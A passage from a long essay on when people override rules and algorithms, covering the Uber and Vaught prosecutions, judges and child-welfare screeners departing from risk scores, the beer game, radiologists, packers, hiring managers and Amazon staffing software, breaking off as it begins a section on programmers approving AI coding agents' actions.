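Vasquez's case depends more on how she was using her phone, which is disputed. An operator who streams a programme while responsible for a moving car knows the rule against it and the reason for that rule, so a just culture would permit punishment. If she was reading work messages, her behaviour was closer to the at-risk category, and an investigator would need to know whether Uber expected operators to answer them on the road.

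### For and against prosecution

Prosecution treats the deaths of Murphey and Herzberg as public wrongs, not only as lessons in system design. A driver who killed someone while looking at a phone in an ordinary car could expect criminal charges, and it would be odd if a job supervising an automated car gave more protection. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only". Other routes to accountability can also fail. Vanderbilt's settlement prevents Murphey's family from speaking publicly about her death, and the Tennessee nursing board revoked Vaught's licence only after the case became criminal.

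The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that the criminal case brought the details into the public record. This only partly supports prosecuting, since the federal inspectors had already published the timeline and the hospital's failures in November 2018.

Deterrence is a weaker argument than it may seem. The threat of punishment cannot deter people from an error they do not know they are making, although it might affect earlier choices, such as whether to skip a label or pick up a phone. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Uber's experience is consistent with this. Its operators could already be dismissed for using a phone, but they had little reason to expect that anyone would look at the video. After the crash, Uber installed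 cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These alerts probably do more to keep operators watching the road than a small chance of prosecution after a death. Neither case provides data on how prosecution affected the behaviour of other nurses or operators.

Opponents of prosecution mainly fear that people will stop reporting mistakes. Vaught makes this argument in paid talks to hospital and industry audiences, and gave more than 20 of them in 2025. Her case supports the worry, because she disclosed the error immediately and went on trial, while the hospital that failed to report it was not tried. Airlines' protected reporting schemes rest on similar reasoning.

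The evidence that fear suppresses reporting is mostly indirect. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight hospital units and found more recorded drug errors where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes openly. She attributed much of the difference to more reporting rather than worse care. The sample was small, and the nurses were reacting to their managers, not to the possibility of a trial. Still, the threat of prison would probably frighten people at least as much as a manager's anger.

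Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list and introduced the "PARA" search before prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. Uber restored the second operator, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Internal reviews, federal inspectors and the suspension of testing had therefore produced the main safety changes without a criminal conviction. Some later improvements may owe more to the publicity around Vaught's trial. The two largest cabinet makers now follow a recommendation from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a safety organisation, to require more than two letters in a search, and many hospitals have extended barcode checks to every place where patients receive drugs.

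Kentucky's legislature responded to Vaught's conviction by unanimously passing a law, in force since 2024, that gives health workers immunity from prosecution for mistakes at work. The law does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so prosecutors and courts there must still decide whether a mistake amounts to either. Some people find any such protection too generous. After hearing Vaught in March 2026, a retired nurse wrote to a Nashville radio station that mistakes like hers could never be justified. Vanderbilt's spokesman declined to say what the hospital had learned from the death.

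## Judges and child-welfare screeners who may depart from a risk score

A judge who overrides a risk score uses a power that the law deliberately leaves to judges, unlike a nurse who skips a safeguard by overriding a drug cabinet. No single departure breaks a rule, so drift is harder to recognise here than at Tokaimura. Courts and child-protection agencies decide thousands of similar cases, so researchers can test whether departures do more good than harm, which they could not learn from one accident.

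### How a score works and who has the last word

A risk score uses a person's records to estimate the chance of some unwanted event. At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool gave each defendant points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It converted the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. The judge could override either recommendation for any reason.

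Child-protection hotlines use similar scores. A screener who receives a report of suspected abuse or neglect must decide whether to send an investigator (screen the case in) or not (screen it out). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. It used government records to estimate how likely a child was to be living away from home, or to be the subject of another report, in the following months. It rated both risks from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the higher number. If the rating for living away from home was 18 or more, the screen displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still screen the case out if a supervisor agreed.

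The freedom to depart from a score is part of the legal justification for using scores at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016. Both courts allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would decide how much weight to give them. Laws that require a human overseer rest on a similar assumption. A judge who followed every score without thinking would therefore not be using the scores as these courts intended.

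### Kentucky's judges return to earlier habits

Kentucky had used some form of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, but judges could ignore it. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider the risk score. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* explains that the law also made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason.

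Megan Stevenson, a law professor, measured the effect in a 2018 study. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the change, the share of people who left jail without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, although nobody had repealed the law or announced a change of policy. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

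Returning to cash bail could make sense to each judge. The public can blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who received a recommendation to release can point to it afterwards. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without such recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, the score worked partly by changing who would take the blame, and a judge who stopped relying on it gave up that protection.

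*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judicial resistance to risk scores, reports that the tool widened racial disparities in pretrial release across the state and ultimately did not increase the number of releases. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the wider gap to judges overriding lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often.

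The second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants the same. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, and judges in one county follow the recommendation to release more often than judges in the other.

| County | Recommendations followed | Black defendants who go home | White defendants who go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 |
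| Second | 50% | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Both | 65% | 330 of 600 (55%) | 970 of 1,400 (69%) |

A judge in either county could check their own record and find no disparity. As with the units in northern Iraq, only someone who can compare all the local practices can see the harm.

### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia adopted risk scores for felony sentencing statewide in 2002 to send fewer people to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

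The judges' departures from the recommendations showed a consistent pattern of leniency toward young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool rated them as high risk, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The judges only partly offset the tool's effect. The Washington Informer reports that after the change, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that young people's sentences would have increased further if the judges had followed every recommendation.

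These judges were lenient without having spotted an error in the score. They could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence was wrong. Data on reoffending cannot settle whether their leniency was a failure of the reform or a correction to it, because that depends on the purpose of sentencing.

The evidence on race is less clear. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Virginia judges who used the tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, according to *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0* in Bacon's Rebellion. Both findings can be true if the disparity existed before the tool and stayed about the same size.

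### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia departed from the scores, but the evidence from those states doesn't show whether they predicted behaviour better or worse than the tool. Some estimates of the harm from judges' discretion are very high. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that machine-learning models could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Any such estimate has to deal with missing data, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, no one can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

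Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 9 of whom missed court or were rearrested. The judge detained the other 10, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The algorithm's failure rate would have been between 11% (9 of 80), if none of those 10 had failed, and 24% (19 of 80), if all of them had. The judge's 15% falls within that range, so these records can't show whether the judge's choices were better than the algorithm's.

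Child-welfare screeners have the same problem. As Carnegie Mellon University notes in its account of the Allegheny research, they learn whether an allegation was well founded only if they send someone to investigate. The results of an override are often easier to measure in commercial work, such as stock ordering.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's staffing rota to work around the lack of outcomes for detained defendants. Defendants saw whichever judge was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts received similar mixes of defendants. Some judges were much more lenient than others, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have detained.

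Suppose the algorithm would release a certain group of defendants. Judges who release 80% of this group see 12% of those people get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. In the real data, the estimate was 13.8%. The researchers repeated the calculation at different cut-off scores to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a lenient judge would look less skilled simply for having released more people.

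The method assumes that the trend among judges continues in a straight line up to 100%, although other ways of extending it gave similar results. If the researchers had not used the rota, the records would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### How well the judges' overrides turned out

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release far more often, judges detained people against its recommendation slightly more often than they released them against it, in about 10% of all cases compared with 9%.

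At the same release rate, the judges' choices led on average to 2.4 percentage points more missed court dates and new arrests than the algorithm's, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the rest, and for similar kinds of defendants. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, except that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be that they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state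 addresses. They set cash bail more often, whereas the better judges more often required treatment or counselling.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this evidence suggestive because of the small number of judges. The working conditions also matter. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing and seldom questioned the defendant. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges with time to ask questions might learn something useful, or they might misread the extra information.

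A court could not reserve the power to override for the best 10% of judges, because the judges averaged only about 600 cases each, and their individual results were too imprecise to identify the best reliably. An administrator who wanted fewer bad overrides could restrict all judges, which would lose the contribution of the best ones, or try to teach the others what the best ones do. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on relevant facts that the tool leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test this.

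### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives several reasons for letting people override a risk score. People may see an individual judgement as more legitimate than a rule, a case may have unusual features, and the data behind the score may be wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool provided an accidental test of the last reason. For some time after the county introduced the tool, the database returned zeros for some of a family's records. Most scores stayed close to their correct value, but some were far too high or too low.

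De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers decisions on 11,802 reports up to the end of 2017. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those given that label by mistake, even though closing a case labelled mandatory required a supervisor's approval.

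Screeners were better at noticing danger that the score had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations tended to support these choices. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range. The figures on services don't cover the cases that screeners closed.

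The screeners corrected scores that were too high less consistently than scores that were too low, mainly in the highest range. This is understandable, since a needless investigation is less frightening than leaving a child in danger. But the safeguard therefore protected children from being overlooked more than it protected families from intrusion.

The study also does not show that screeners knew the scores were faulty. They could still see the correct records in the county's database and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so they may have reached their own view from better information. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well, which is the problem of fading skill that Bainbridge described in control rooms. A county that wants screeners to catch bad scores should therefore give them access to the original records and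 time to read them.

### Two more recent studies from Colorado

The Allegheny fault showed what happened when the tool was wrong, while *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a working tool helped. The trial, with a sample of 4,681, randomized whether a team of social workers could consult a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Teams did not have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

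Children whose cases came to teams with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family, which reduces the problem of unseen outcomes, but they miss abuse that never leads to a hospital visit.

The improvement did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved teams from searching through a family's history and left them more attention for recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every child with a high score would not have helped. These estimates are weaker evidence than the main result because they come from calculations, as legal and practical constraints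 ruled out a group of families for whom the algorithm decided everything.

In Douglas County, also in Colorado, a tool of similar design had much less influence. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports, some discussed with access to the score and some without. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range, such as a 12 that one worker called "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision.

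Some of the workers' explanations were good, because the tool did not use the current report and its score could not reflect an injury described there. Others rested on a misunderstanding, because workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool didn't use criminal records. Some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training material.

The point at which staff see the score may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Douglas County told teams to look at the score only after they had discussed the case and reached a view. This protects them from automation bias, but it also means that they already have a position to defend when they see the score. The studies differ in other ways too, and the Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, so the comparison cannot prove that the timing of the score caused the difference.

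### Whether screeners reduce racial disparities

Allegheny County adopted its tool partly to reduce racial bias. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises research that found the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions. According to this research, workers reduced the disparity by using their discretion to depart from the tool's recommendations.

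Other research suggests that the tool helped reduce racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the tool was introduced, screeners investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Grimon and Mills cite two further studies, from 2019 and 2024, in which racial disparities in child-protection interventions fell once workers could consult a score.

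Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The GroupLens research estimates what would have happened if the county had obeyed the tool, which it never planned to do, while the before-and-after studies estimate what would have happened without the tool. Workers using a tool could be fairer than either the workers or the tool alone, and the Colorado trial suggests this. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after allowing for differences in risk. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm. The teams' judgement also seems to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from the extra investigations that would have resulted from following the algorithm alone.

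Black children made up only 4% of that sample, so the result needs confirmation in a place like Allegheny County. A smaller gap could also mean that investigators are missing children who need help, so it is not always fairer. Concern about bias has already led some American states to hold off on adopting such tools.

### What counts as drift when the rules allow departures

An official who overrides a risk score is still following the approved procedure if it tells them to consider the score and then decide. *Man and machine* reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial tool 70% of the time, and that several studies from 2025 found frequent overrides. The number of overrides reveals little, because the same rate could come from judges who use good information or from judges who add noise, as it did in the mid-Atlantic city.

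A more useful test is what the official's judgement adds. A screener who investigates despite a low score because today's report describes an injury is adding new information, which is how discretion is meant to be used. The Virginia judges added a different aim. Sentencing law allows judges to weigh several aims, so each lenient sentence could be proper. But their consistent leniency amounted to a sentencing policy for the young that differed from the tool's and that no legislature had voted on. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so habitual leniency towards the young regardless of those risks would have been drift.

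Drift can also occur when a required step becomes a formality. A Kentucky judge who glances at the score and sets the same cash bail as before 2011 has formally complied. The rule requiring judges to give reasons did not stop them from drifting back toward their earlier practice. Its separate effect is unknown because it was introduced together with the mandatory score and the new default. But writing a reason takes a judge very little effort if nobody reads it, and in Bovens's terms it creates accountability only if some forum can question the judge about it. Allegheny County had a stricter rule, which required a second person to agree before a screener could close a flagged case. Screeners still closed about a third of these cases, so the rule left room for discretion, though no one compared it with a system that had no such rule.

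The feedback judges get in the ordinary course of work is one-sided. They hear when someone who was released commits a violent crime, but never learn which detainees would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in the misconduct rate among those they released. A fairer report would compare each judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate, but with about 600 cases per judge, differences in results would often reflect luck rather than skill. Courts could produce more reliable figures by pooling judges or years, but each judge would then learn less about their own decisions.

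## Stock orders, scan queues and warehouse packing, where the cost of discretion can be measured

The results of discretion are easier to observe in stock control, scan reading and warehouse packing than in bail hearings, because computers record almost every decision along with the time it took or the money it cost. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of departing from the recommended order, and some companies have let them run randomised trials.

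### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game is a classroom exercise from MIT that models a supply chain with four players. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, each player decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive if the supplier has it in stock. Sterman (1987) used the game as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*.

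A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes a customer costs $1. The four players try to minimize their team's total cost but may not talk to one another. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others know their own stock and the orders that reach them.

Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases move through each stage every week. From week 5 until the end, customers buy 8 cases a week. This is the only outside change.

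Suppose each player orders as many cases as their own customer just ordered, plus a quarter of the number needed to bring stock back to 12, rounded to a whole case. In week 5 the retailer receives 4 cases and sells 8, so stock falls from 12 to 8 and the retailer orders 8 + 1 = 9. The wholesaler gets this order in week 6, receives 4 cases, ships 9 and has 7 left, so it orders 9 + 1 = 10.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
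|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 33 |

By week 10 the factory starts brewing 33 cases to meet a demand for 8. Each player passes on the increase and adds something to refill their own stock, so the swing grows at every stage. This is called the bullwhip effect. The delay makes it worse, because a player who looks only at the stock in hand reorders for the same shortage before the first delivery arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one comes.

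Real players did much the same. Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players, including students and business executives. The factory's orders peaked at 32 cases on average. The average team spent $2,028, while a simulated team that followed a simple ordering rule, using no more information than the players had, spent $204. The lowest possible cost may be below $204, since Sterman searched only among rules of that kind.

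The players' orders fitted the same kind of rule, but with different settings. The $204 team counted every case already on order, whereas the players on average counted only about a third of them. When Sterman replaced the players with the rules that best described their behaviour, costs fell by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from the players' habit of neglecting beer on order and little of it from erratic ordering.

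Some players used the same freedom to choose better than others. In one game, the factory's player ignored beer already in production, and as the distributor's orders rose to 20 cases a week, the factory's rose to 50. In another, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory's player counted everything in production and placed orders that reduced the swing.

Players seldom recognised that they had helped cause the trouble. Afterwards Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, and most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, with peaks of 12 to 40 cases. Many blamed the customers for their losses, and some did not believe the true figures. A rise and fall was a reasonable guess for players at the factory, because the orders they received had risen steeply and then collapsed. But it led players to ask for better demand forecasts, which would not have helped anyone who kept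 ignoring beer already on order.

### Whether it helps to show everyone's stock

If the players overreact because they cannot see one another, a shared display might solve the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this with 88 business students at the University of Minnesota. The experimenters told everyone that demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases a week, and left this information on the board. When players know how demand varies, theory says they should pass on the orders they receive without amplifying them.

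Croson and Donohue measured the swings in each player's orders by their variance, which is larger when orders are further from their average. Half the students played without seeing anyone else's stock, and in their games the swings grew at 82% of the steps up the supply chain. The other half had a bar chart of all four players' stock, updated every week.

| Player | Order variance, own stock visible | Order variance, everyone's stock visible | Reduction |
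|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The chart mostly helped the two players furthest from the customer. Croson and Donohue suggest that these players could see a shortage developing at the retailer and prepare for it, instead of taking a sudden large order as a sign of lasting demand. Of the 44 students who had the chart, 42 still gave too little weight to goods on order. Experience may not correct this mistake either, since 15 of 16 logistics professionals made it in an informal session, though their swings were smaller.

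The evidence that the chart helps overall is modest. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) gives the original result a p-value of 0.056, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1 time in 18. The team repeated the experiment with 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Typical order swings were smaller with the chart at both universities, but the difference was statistically significant only at Wisconsin. Some of the Dallas students played online from home, and both groups included a few players whose orders varied wildly.

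A display like the board that would show each crew the state of all four barriers can therefore help people anticipate what others will do, but is less likely to change how they handle their own part of the work. Croson and Donohue also speculate that a company with a limited budget should first show the retailer's stock to the factory, since the factory's stock seemed to be of little use to the retailer.

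### Radiologists who reorder their queue

Players in the beer game have to choose an order size every week, whereas radiologists who read scans from a queue could take the next one but often pick another. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million readings at a large practice that assigned scans to doctors' queues at random. The practice expected doctors to read scans in order of arrival but let them choose a different order.

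Doctors departed from the order mainly by grouping similar scans and bringing forward those they expected to finish quickly. They reordered more as they gained experience, which resembles drift, although the practice allowed reordering.

Simply comparing speeds could be misleading, because doctors might reorder more on difficult days. But assignment was random, so luck determined whether a doctor had a quick scan or a similar one further down the queue. The researchers used this chance variation to separate the effect of reordering from the doctor's reasons for doing it, and found that reordering made doctors slower. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported that it lengthened reading times by 13%, and that reading in order would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profit by 3%.

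The estimate of how much time reordering costs depends on the statistical model. In the online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues report estimates that work out at roughly 5 to 11% more reading time for a doctor just starting out, plus about 4% when the doctor jumped ahead to a quick scan. More experienced doctors reordered more often but lost less time whenever they did.

The doctors read faster when the queue happened to deliver similar scans one after another, as one would expect from repetition, but when they searched for similar scans themselves, they lost more time than they gained. A practice could therefore keep the benefit by having the computer group the scans before a doctor opens the queue.

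Picking quick scans probably also feels efficient, because the list shrinks faster. Suppose three scans arrive that take 10, 4 and 1 minutes to read. If the doctor reads them in order of arrival, they are finished after 10, 14 and 15 minutes. If the doctor takes the shortest first and spends half a minute choosing each of the first two, they are finished after 1.5, 6 and 16 minutes. The doctor clears two scans early and is unlikely to notice that the whole list took a minute longer.

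This example also shows a limit of the study's main measure. The average wait falls from 13 minutes to about 8, so most of these patients benefit even though the doctor works more slowly. The patient with the long scan waits 6 minutes more, which could matter a great deal if that scan is the urgent one. Over a full shift, the lost minutes also delay everyone further back in the queue. Judging the doctors' choice therefore requires knowing which scans were urgent as well as how fast the doctors read them.

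Bernardo Quiroga of West Virginia University and his colleagues studied some of these effects on other people, using data from an online platform where radiologists working from home choose scans from a shared pool (Imaging Technology News, 2023). They concluded that such systems contribute to delays that keep hospital beds occupied. The data covered 2.1 million scans, 62 hospitals and 115 radiologists (Medical Xpress, 2023). The hospitals gave each scan one of four priorities. An "expedited" scan had low medical urgency, but a patient might be waiting for it before going home. When a radiologist leaves such a scan until later, the hospital loses the use of a bed but the radiologist is unaffected.

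### Packers who choose a larger box

In warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box and in what order, aiming to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures slowed packing overall.

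Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has a better solution, based on information the algorithm lacks. A packer might see, for example, that a coat will fold smaller than its listed dimensions. In a complexity deviation, the packer cannot or does not want to carry out the instruction exactly. If the recommended box will hold everything only when six items go in at particular angles, a packer may try it, give up and fetch a larger one.

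The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box. A new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages in advance, as an alternative to ordering packers to obey. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the model picked out, packers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. The saving applies only to those packages, so the gain for a whole warehouse would be smaller.

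Like the managers at Tokaimura, Alibaba changed its procedure to fit what workers were already doing. But it first tested the change against the old procedure, and the worst likely result was some wasted cardboard. The trial also suggests that when workers often depart from an instruction, the instruction itself can be at fault. The original algorithm was based only on volume and left out the packers' time.

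### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers have more reason than packers to claim special knowledge, because they meet the applicants. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested that claim in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while green ones were available. In jobs with high turnover, how long a person stays is a useful measure of a good hire.

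People hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. This suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken judgement, because if managers had made them mainly on the basis of useful information that wasn't in the test, those who made more exceptions should have done at least as well as the rest.

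The study compares managers' average results, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. Employers also care about more than length of stay, and a manager might reasonably prefer a brilliant worker who leaves after a year. Still, the pattern resembles the one Angelova and colleagues found among bail judges.

### When an override adds value

Overrides that lose money on average can include some that save it. In a hypothetical shop, a computer recommends 1,000 stock orders a week. The manager knows something relevant about 50 of them, such as a school fair on Saturday, and saves $20 each time she changes one. She also changes 300 others out of habit, losing $5 each time. Her overrides gain $1,000 and lose $1,500, so the shop would be $500 a week better off if it banned them, but $1,500 better off if she made only the 50 good ones.

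Those 50 are difficult to identify in advance. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or when conditions were very uncertain. A new product has no sales record, so a manager's knowledge of similar products may be the best information available. Managers did harm when they gave in to pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with an accurate forecast. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment covering about 1,888 retail products, likewise argues that uncertainty and the length of the forecast affect accuracy.

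Overrides made from habit are harder to justify. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders that an automatic ordering system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. A manager with special knowledge would sometimes do either, but managers who routinely do both may be keeping to their old timetable.

Incentives matter as much as information. A beer-game player who orders too much passes part of the cost to the supplier, and a radiologist who leaves an awkward scan in the queue passes the cost to a hospital. Better training would do little to change this. The organisation would have to charge the cost to the person who causes it, or let someone who can see the whole system make the decision.

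### Amazon's staffing software

These questions are central to a recent dispute at Amazon over who decides where warehouse employees work. The company has used staffing software for years, including a program called AutoFlow that, according to BloombergQuint, updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. In 2019 executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on AutoFlow and override it only if they saw something go wrong. At first the program overreacted to modest changes, much as the beer-game players did. A former shipping manager there said he found it hard to accept having to follow the software when his team could do better without it.

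In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about newer systems that calculate how many people each area needs and recommend moving workers between areas. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, Amazon planned to extend the systems to dozens of North American sites and expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch the automation off or worked around it. According to the documents, some areas were overstaffed and some managers edited time records to conceal hours.

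The managers' reasons included complaints, reported in El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, that the software moved people away after a brief dip in packages, although the work could return within minutes. Others said it left workers idle while different systems synchronised, or sent packages round the building several times. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. These managers were claiming to have information that the software lacked. But IT之家 also reports that some managers wanted to keep extra people in their own area to protect its productivity, which could leave another area short.

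Amazon disputed the report. A spokesman said that the company was testing the technology at a few American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. He also said the documents included early planning material, and the company described the savings as theoretical. The messages record what some managers thought, which doesn't establish whether the overrides cost or saved money.

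According to one of the internal documents, Amazon could not meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Enforcement was the goal for 2026, according to another. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* similarly reports that constant overrides seemed to hinder efforts to improve the system. If managers follow only the recommendations they already agree with, the results don't show how accurate the others are. But enforcing every recommendation would prevent Amazon from seeing what managers would have done instead.

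A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Managers would have to follow the software on randomly chosen shifts, except in an emergency. On the other shifts, they could override it and would record why. The Colorado child-welfare trial used a similar approach. Amazon would need to compare costs across the whole building, because a manager who keeps three spare workers may improve the figures for one area while packages pile up in the next.

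## Programmers who approve the actions of AI agents

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents tend to approve almost everything, whereas bail judges and warehouse managers often overrule a machine when they would do better to follow it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, often taking many steps in response to one instruction. It works with permissions that the programmer or employer has given it, so its mistakes can reach live systems.

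Most of the detailed figures on this kind of supervision come from Anthropic, which makes and sells the coding agent Claude Code. The company can analyse millions of sessions that outsiders cannot see, but it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer.

### How an agent asks for permission

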